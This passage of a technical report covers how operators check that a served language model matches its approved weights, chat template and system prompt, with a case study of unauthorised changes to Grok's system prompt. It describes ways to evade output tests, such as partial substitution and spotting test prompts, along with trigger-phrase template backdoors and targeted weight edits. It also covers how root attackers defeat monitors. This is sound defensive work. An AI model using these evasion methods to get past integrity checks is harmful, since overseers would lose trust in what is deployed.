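### Checks on weights in memory

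Sentry, the hashing system by Gan and Ghodsi, computes a digest once the weights have reached the GPU. An operator could repeat that computation while the model is running. Assuming the GPUs together hash 50 GB per second, a pass over the 140 GB model would take 2.8 seconds, and one pass every ten minutes would use about 0.5% of the GPUs' time.

Many serving programs merge or rearrange weights while loading them and divide a large model among several GPUs, so the digests of the weights in memory may not match the one in the release record. To get the expected digests, the operator has to load the approved files on a trusted machine with the same software and GPU layout and record the digests there.

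Checking a random sample of the weights can reveal some edits with much less work than checking all of them. Suppose a ROME edit changes one table that holds 235 million of the model's 70 billion weights (0.34%). If nearly every block of that table changes, checking about 900 random 4,096-byte blocks of the model gives a 95% chance of finding the edit. As with files on disk, the operator still needs full passes over the weights to find very small edits.

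Rehashing, like a file scan, can miss an edit that is reversed between checks. If checks come at unpredictable times, ten minutes apart on average, an edit that lasts one minute has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being detected. The system prompt also needs separate treatment, because it sits in memory next to conversations that change constantly. A serving program could log a digest of the prompt it used for each request.

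A sensor can look for the code that changes a model. Stealthium, where Stojaczyk and Tinoco work, sells a sensor that links every task a program sends to the GPU with the Python code that issued it. A library that edits weights sends extra tasks, so the sensor can identify the library. Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe detecting the weight changes themselves as ongoing research. Their laboratory attack shows that the idea can work, but detection and false-alarm rates can't be estimated from one attack on a small model. The tracing part of the sensor should also miss a change written by a compromised DPU, because that change would involve no GPU task from Python.

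Both methods work only if the host is uncompromised. Software on the host starts the hash computation and compares the result, so an attacker with root access can make that software report the expected digest. The same attacker can stop or alter the sensor.

GPU confidential mode reduces that dependence. According to NVIDIA, encrypted memory keeps the host from accessing the weights while the model runs. Lin and colleagues, discussing GPUHammer, add that this mode assigns each GPU to a single confidential virtual machine, so another customer's data cannot share its memory. The mode should also stop a compromised DPU from editing protected memory in the usual way, though the operator still has to trust the makers of the processor and GPU.

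Confidential mode doesn't protect the model from software inside the virtual machine. A malicious Python package there can edit the weights as easily as on an ordinary server. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it won't normally reveal the edit.

| Check | What it can reveal or prevent | Does it trust the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Rehashing on the GPU | Reveals changed weights at the next pass | Yes |
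| Sensor for GPU tasks | Reveals unexpected code that edits weights | Yes |
| GPU confidential mode | Prevents edits by the host and other customers | No, but it trusts the software inside the virtual machine |

Combining the first and last of these makes sense. If the measured image contains the hashing program, the host's administrators can't alter the program, and it can detect edits by other code in the virtual machine. Malicious code that gains root inside the virtual machine could still interfere with it.

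### Comparing a server with a trusted copy

An operator can also test a server without trusting any software on it. A separate machine sends a set of prompts and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The test covers everything that affects the answers, including the chat template, the system prompt and the weights in memory.

The simplest output test sends fixed prompts and requires identical replies. Language models normally pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the tester sets the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, making the model always pick the most probable token. Even at this setting, two servers correctly running the same model can give different replies.

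The reason is rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice also leaves 2048. But adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2048 + 2 is 2050. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model outputs. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the answer may differ completely.

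Weight2Shell, published in November 2026, shows that identical weights can behave differently on different hardware. A matching digest therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as it did when the organisation tested it. Operators should run their approval tests on the GPU type and software versions that will serve users, and repeat them when either changes.

The trusted copy used for comparison should also run on matching hardware. Some serving software can fix the order of its calculations, though this usually makes it slower. If that makes repeated runs bit-for-bit identical, any difference from the trusted copy is grounds for an alarm. Otherwise, the operator needs a statistical test.

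Such a test assumes that the server is running the approved model, and raises an alarm if the observed difference would be very unlikely under that assumption. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong, and its power is the probability of an alarm when someone has replaced the model. A test that runs every hour would produce more than one false alarm a day at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about one every six weeks at 0.1%.

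Token probabilities carry more information than text. A quantised copy may output the same word as the original but give it a probability of 0.61 where the original gives 0.64. An operator can run the trusted copy many times, record how much the probabilities vary from rounding alone, and set the alarm threshold just above that range. Many commercial APIs return only text, which makes it much harder for a customer to detect a replacement.

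### Audits of models behind an API

Researchers have developed text-only tests mainly for customers who suspect that a provider is saving money by serving a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets of samples. Let *k* be the share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same symbol. Then:

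`MMD² = mean k among trusted answers + mean k among API answers − 2 × mean k between the two sets`

If answers agree at 40% of positions within each set and at 40% between the sets, the result is 0. If they agree at only 30% between the sets, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is large, a tester can repeatedly mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the value. If the tester raises an alarm when the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

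The test was poor at detecting quantisation. With the smaller models in the study, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, so it flagged a quantised model about as often as the genuine one. It did better with larger models when the provider replaced the model entirely, but failed again when the provider used the substitute for only a random share of answers. When that share was 20%, the power fell to about 5%.

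The formula explains much of this drop. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the difference between the API's answers and the genuine ones is ρ times what it would be under full substitution. MMD² is a squared distance, so it is multiplied by ρ². At 20% substitution, MMD² falls to 4% of its full-substitution value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution.

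False alarms are also a problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that the measured distance between two instances of the same model can be quite large, even at a reputable provider such as Together.ai. A tester who sets the threshold using only one local copy may accuse an honest provider.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester generates many answers to each prompt on a trusted copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them by a numerical score. With 99 answers from the trusted copy, the genuine model's answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. If the ranks bunch together over many prompts, the API is probably serving something other than the genuine model.

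In *API-TAIL* (2026), the tester runs each returned text through the trusted copy to compute the probability of every token under the approved model. A substitute sometimes produces tokens that the approved model would almost never produce. The test works on any text, and the tester doesn't need token probabilities or control of the temperature from the provider.

Distinctive answers can also help detect partial substitution, even if they are rare. Suppose a substitute gives an identifiable answer to 10% of prompts, the approved model practically never gives such an answer, and the provider uses the substitute for 5% of requests. Each prompt then has a 0.5% chance of producing an identifiable answer, and about 600 prompts, which most customers can afford, give a 95% chance of at least one. This calculation is optimistic because an older version of the same model may give few such answers.

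*API-TAIL* also addresses the differences between honest providers, which choose their own temperature, limits on improbable tokens, repetition penalties, default system prompt and serving software, and usually don't document these choices. If a test compares the API with only one reference set-up, any of these choices can look like a different model. A fair test has to accept the approved model under every reasonable combination of settings, which makes a subtle substitution harder to detect.

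An operator testing its own server is better placed than a customer. It knows the approved settings and wants to find any unexplained change to the temperature or system prompt. It can also run a narrower test, using token probabilities and many more prompts.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies relays, which are intermediaries that pass customers' requests to other companies' models. Its method detects full replacement and is also meant to identify the substitute and estimate what share of requests goes to it. The evaluation averages results across pairs of claimed and substituted models, weighting each pair equally. This average can look good because most pairs are easy to tell apart, but customers may worry most about being served a model closely related to the one they paid for.

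### Ways to pass an output test

A dishonest provider can evade these tests mainly by using the substitute for only some requests, or by recognising test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. The rank-based study therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary user traffic. A fixed list of questions sent every hour from the same address would be easy to recognise.

Keeping the genuine example model available for tests takes another 140 GB of GPU memory, which removes much of the saving for a provider that wants to cut costs. An intruder who wants to influence answers has less reason to care, since the victim pays for the hardware.

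Partial substitution can also happen without any attempt to evade a test. If an attacker alters one of 20 servers behind a shared address, only about 5% of requests reach the altered model, so an operator who tests through that address gets the weak signal described above. Testing each server separately avoids this problem, because all the answers in the altered server's test come from the altered model.

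Targeted edits are harder to detect by testing outputs. Fogel and colleagues' altered chat template behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared, so no number of prompts without the phrase would have exposed it. Similarly, arithmetic questions may not expose a model that someone has edited to give false odds of a war. Precise token probabilities might show small side effects of an edit to the weights, but an altered template has no side effects until its trigger appears.

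Operators can reduce this weakness by testing real traffic. They can copy a random sample of requests, along with the answers that users received, to a trusted machine and have the approved model score those answers as in *API-TAIL*. An attacker can't recognise the test prompts, because any request might be in the sample. If the subject the attacker targeted comes up often enough, the sample will include it, so operators don't have to guess what it is. Scoring a finished answer is also faster than writing one, since the model can process all its tokens together. However, operators have to protect the copied conversations, and a subtle edit to the model may still produce answers that the approved model could plausibly have given.

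## Control over who can approve a change

Every check described so far compares a server with an approved state, such as a digest in the configuration text, a monitoring baseline or a published boot measurement. Anyone who can change the approved state can therefore pass every check. If a release approver puts the digest of a sabotaged model into the example server's configuration, Nix downloads that model, the kernel protects it from changes, and the attestation report matches its new reference value.

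An outsider who steals an approver's password can also approve changes. Google (2019) counts this as insider risk, along with employees who misuse their own access, because the same controls work against both.

### From an edited text to a running model

To change the example server, an engineer edits the text in the configuration repository and a reviewer accepts the edit. A build machine turns the text into a system and uploads the packages to a binary cache. The release team signs the model, and a deployment tool switches the server to the new system. When something breaks, administrators can bypass this process with an emergency account.

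| Point on the path | What one compromised person or key could do | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration repository | Its administrator could switch off the review rule and change the approved digest | A second approval for changes to the rule itself |
| Reviewer | Approve an attacker's edit | A reviewer who checks the digest against the test record |
| Build machine | Put an altered serving program or another digest into the next system, while the text stays correct | Independent rebuilds or attestable builds |
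| Binary cache | With the cache's signing key, supply altered programs to every server | A key in protected hardware; comparison with independent builds |
| Model-signing key | Sign any model; servers that also pin a digest would still reject it | A key in protected hardware that two people must unlock |
| Deployment tool | Install another system, or an old one, on every server | A check of the release record that the tool can't override |
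| Emergency account | Anything that root can do | Access that expires and leaves a record elsewhere |

The deployment tool deserves particular attention because it usually has root on every server, so an attacker who controls it has root on all of them. Organisations also tend to overlook the repository's administrator, who may be able to disable a strict review rule without anyone else's approval.

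### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only if someone other than its author accepts it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over any particular approver's account, independently of the others. If each of ten approvers can approve a change alone, the attacker's chance of getting at least one account is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If a change needs two approvers, the attacker's chance of getting enough accounts falls to 0.43%. With 30 approvers, it rises to 3.6%, so a shorter list is safer.

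The calculation assumes that approvers fail independently. They don't if one administrator can reset all their passwords, or if a manager can order two of them to sign. They also may not if one AI agent writes a change and another copy of the same model reviews it, because a flaw in the model could affect both.

The reviewer also has to be able to judge the change. When an engineer updates the example model, the edit replaces one digest with another, and nobody can tell from the digest alone whether it belongs to the model that the organisation tested. The team that ran the tests should therefore record the digest of the files it tested, and the reviewer should check that the digest in the change matches the recorded one. If the author edits the change after approval, the approval should lapse.

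Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that several people authorise each model before it goes into production, and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorised version. The log should show who approved the model, what tests they ran and how they intended it to behave. They also warn that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review that access. Requiring two approvers gives little protection if an executive can dismiss both of them.

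### Signing keys in hardware

An attacker who copies a signing key from an ordinary disk can sign replacement models on any machine until every server stops trusting that key. Keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing its key, prevents this copying.

The module will still sign a bad digest if an authorised account requests it. Operators can limit this by requiring two people to unlock the key and by sending a record of each signature to another machine. After a break-in, they can use these records to list the signatures the attacker obtained and reject those releases, which would not be possible if the attacker had copied the key and signed releases elsewhere.

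### Attestable builds

A reviewer reads source code, but the server runs the program that the build machine made from it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders added code to the company's software updates on its build server. The source repository didn't change, so investigators found the added code only by examining the build machines.

Independent rebuilds can expose such tampering if the software builds reproducibly. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, present an alternative for software that doesn't. Their prototype, developed at Cambridge and Linz, works as follows:

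1. A build service starts a fresh protected virtual machine from a public image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A sandbox inside this machine downloads the source code and computes its digest. A small program outside the sandbox stores the digest and refuses any later replacement.
3. The build runs in the sandbox, where its scripts can't reach the stored digest.
4. The sandbox reports the digest of the finished program.
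5. The hardware signs a statement that contains the image's measurement and both digests, and the service publishes it in a public log.

Anyone who receives the program can check within moments which source code it came from. The system adds 42 seconds at start-up and makes builds about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a hardened sandbox. The prototype built the Clang compiler without changes to Clang's code or build scripts. By comparison, Debian's volunteers needed twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible system image.

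The method doesn't detect a backdoor in the source code, though the log helps to find every program built from that code. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, which is Amazon for the prototype because it runs on the Nitro system. The TEE.fail attack showed that attestation keys can leak from Intel processors. For reproducible software, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating the build on protected hardware from several makers. If the results are identical, a recipient needs only one of those makers to be trustworthy, and doesn't have to know which.

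The idea extends to files other than programs. An organisation could in principle run quantisation this way, which would tie the quantised model to the signed original even when nobody can repeat the conversion exactly.

### Public logs as a check on insiders

A public append-only log makes it difficult for an approver to sign a replacement model in secret, if servers accept only releases that appear in the log. The log is a Merkle tree with one entry per release. Its operator can prove that a release is among a million entries by supplying about 20 digests. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so the operator can't remove an entry without being detected.

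A dishonest operator could still show the server one version of the log and everyone else another. Independent witnesses guard against this by signing the top value of the tree they have seen. The server can then refuse a version of the log that too few of them have signed.

The log exposes a bad release but doesn't prevent it. An operator can make the servers wait, say, 24 hours after a release appears in the log before installing it, so that whoever monitors the log has time to object. Logs are also one of the few controls that work against an executive, because people outside the company can keep copies of the entries.

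### Emergency access

Administrators need a way in when the approval system itself fails at night. Without one, they tend to create unofficial routes that nobody monitors.

In a safer design, the administrator gets a credential that expires after, for example, an hour. The machine that issues it should record the access and alert a second team before the administrator reaches the server, since anyone with root there can alter the server's own logs. Any override in `/run` or extra account the administrator created would remain after the credential expires, so the operator should then reinstall the server from the approved image.

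Operators can reduce the need for emergency access by approving a fallback model in advance. If the organisation later withdraws that model, it also has to remove the model's digest from the approved list.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company separates the right to run a service from the right to approve its software. Borg, the system that starts programs on Google's machines, launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to Google.

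An engineer other than the author has to approve most source code before it enters the shared repository. An isolated build system then compiles it and signs a certificate that lists the sources, the build settings and the digests of the results. Each service has a policy that states which code and configuration may run under its identity, and changing the policy requires a review too.

When someone tries to start a program, Borg's controller checks it against this policy, even if the person is otherwise authorised to deploy the service. If the program fails the check, Borg doesn't start it or issue the cryptographic credentials it would need to reach other services.

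On the example server, an administrator can point `model.service` at other weights by changing one option. Under Google's default policy, start-up options go through the same review as code, so a colleague would have to approve the change first. The administrator could still restart the service or move it to another machine.

In an emergency, a developer can override the check by setting a flag and giving a reason. Google logs the details with a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the service's owners and a central security team. Notifying the security team matters if the owner is the attacker. A separate process rechecks running programs at least once a day, but it notifies only the service's owners and leaves the program running.

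The design has gaps when applied to AI. Google exempts some machine-learning code that changes too quickly for human review, and mentions "alternative controls" without describing them. The document covers code and configuration but doesn't discuss model weights. If a reviewed option contains only a storage path, the file at that path can still change after review, so the option needs to contain a digest. The check also wouldn't detect later edits to weights in memory. Google doesn't report how many deployments the check blocks or how often employees override it.

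### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In 2025, xAI had three failures involving the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok. In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He argued that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt.

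On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the change unauthorised and wrote that it directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company added that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It made three promises:

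- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change
- to add checks so that employees can't modify the prompt without review
- to set up a team that monitors Grok's answers around the clock

xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat points out that the company didn't name the person responsible or explain how the change got past the review.

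The July failure, in which Grok praised Hitler, had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code on 7 July brought back outdated instructions. xAI didn't describe this update as unauthorised. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also updated Grok's published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend.

xAI kept its promise to publish the prompts, and xAI lists the collection on its GitHub page. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts had never appeared in the published history. xAI was copying prompts there by hand. The update was also live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which is a poor result for the monitoring team it had promised in May.

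Checks on the weights would not have helped in any of these cases, because nobody had changed the weights. A deployment check like Google's should have stopped the February edit, since one employee acted alone.

Whether monitoring could have caught the May change depends on how the person avoided the review. If they edited the prompt on the live system, a monitor comparing it with the approved text could have raised an alarm within minutes. If they used an administrator's right to accept their own edit, the live prompt and the approved text would have matched, so only a rule that the administrator couldn't switch off, or an alert about the missing review, would have caught it. Output tests had a good chance of catching the change in May, when Grok raised the subject in answer to ordinary questions, but a poor one in February, when the instruction affected only a few topics.

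In July, two people could have approved the update without seeing the outdated instructions, because those came from another part of the code. xAI could have assembled the complete prompt on a test machine and asked a reviewer to approve it. Logging a hash of the prompt with each answer would then have shown whether the live system was using the approved version. These controls can't show whether an approved prompt is wise.

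### Requirements and advice

The closest thing to a legal requirement is SI-7, a control in the catalogue for federal systems kept by NIST, the US standards agency. It requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and a defined response when they find one. Federal agencies must apply it to systems whose failure would cause serious harm, but they choose which files it covers. An agency could therefore meet SI-7 without including model weights, unless its own rules name them.

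SI-7 concerns detection. Other controls in the catalogue govern approval, including one that requires two people to authorise a system change. NIST leaves that control out of its standard sets of controls, so agencies adopt it by choice. In August 2025 NIST proposed AI overlays, which help organisations select and adjust controls for particular uses, including AI development. An overlay doesn't create a legal duty by itself.

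*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends letting only a few privileged users access model weights, under "two-person control" and "two-person integrity". In US government usage, both terms require two authorised people who can each recognise a wrong step, so a colleague who approves a change without understanding it wouldn't count.

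The guide also recommends archiving every release in a tamper-proof location and keeping its hashes in a secure vault or hardware module. Operators should monitor the model's settings for unauthorised changes and run a full evaluation before deploying a new version. For a small organisation, the archived hashes are probably the cheapest and most useful of these measures, because they provide a baseline that the server's administrators can't alter.

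RAND's publications are also advice. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a 2024 report that Irregular's chief executive wrote with RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. It focuses mainly on preventing theft because, as RAND explains, an attacker who obtains the weights can abuse them almost without restraint. Reaching a high level therefore mainly shows that a developer's weights are hard to steal.

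RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists 19 controls for model weights, including regular integrity checks, the use of hashes and digital signatures, and a central inventory of the models in production. None of them requires a second person's approval.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is much more demanding. This draft extends NIST's catalogue to RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. It requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. Under an extension of SI-7, AI chips with access to the weights may run only authorised, signed code. The draft comes from a non-profit group and is not binding. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but the group states that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement.

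### What AI developers have committed to

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that companies and governments give integrity too little attention, while secrecy has at least a partial framework. Developers' public commitments show the same imbalance. For example, in the risk framework it published three months after the May incident, xAI (2025) said its information security was sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information.

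Its successor, from xAI (2026), adds insiders and state-sponsored attackers to the threats the company plans for. It lists encrypted weights, access based on an employee's role, and monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer. It doesn't mention who must approve a new model or a change to the prompt. This is a serious omission, because it counts system prompts among the safeguards that make Grok refuse dangerous requests. An employee who can edit the prompt without anyone else's approval can remove one of those safeguards without touching the weights.

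Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to model weights and has tightened its procedures for managing changes. It presented these measures mainly as protection against theft, but if the two-person rule covers write access, it can also stop a single employee from overwriting the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne give direct edits to weights a low priority because deleted or randomly altered weights are easy to detect. This is too optimistic for targeted edits like the one Stojaczyk and Tinoco demonstrated, which changed a model's answer about one subject. Banerjee and Aarne take the replacement of a whole model more seriously. They recommend signing versions throughout development and regularly checking the served model against its approved hash, preferably through hardware. They acknowledge that many of their proposed measures slow developers down, which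 may explain why few companies have promised to adopt them.
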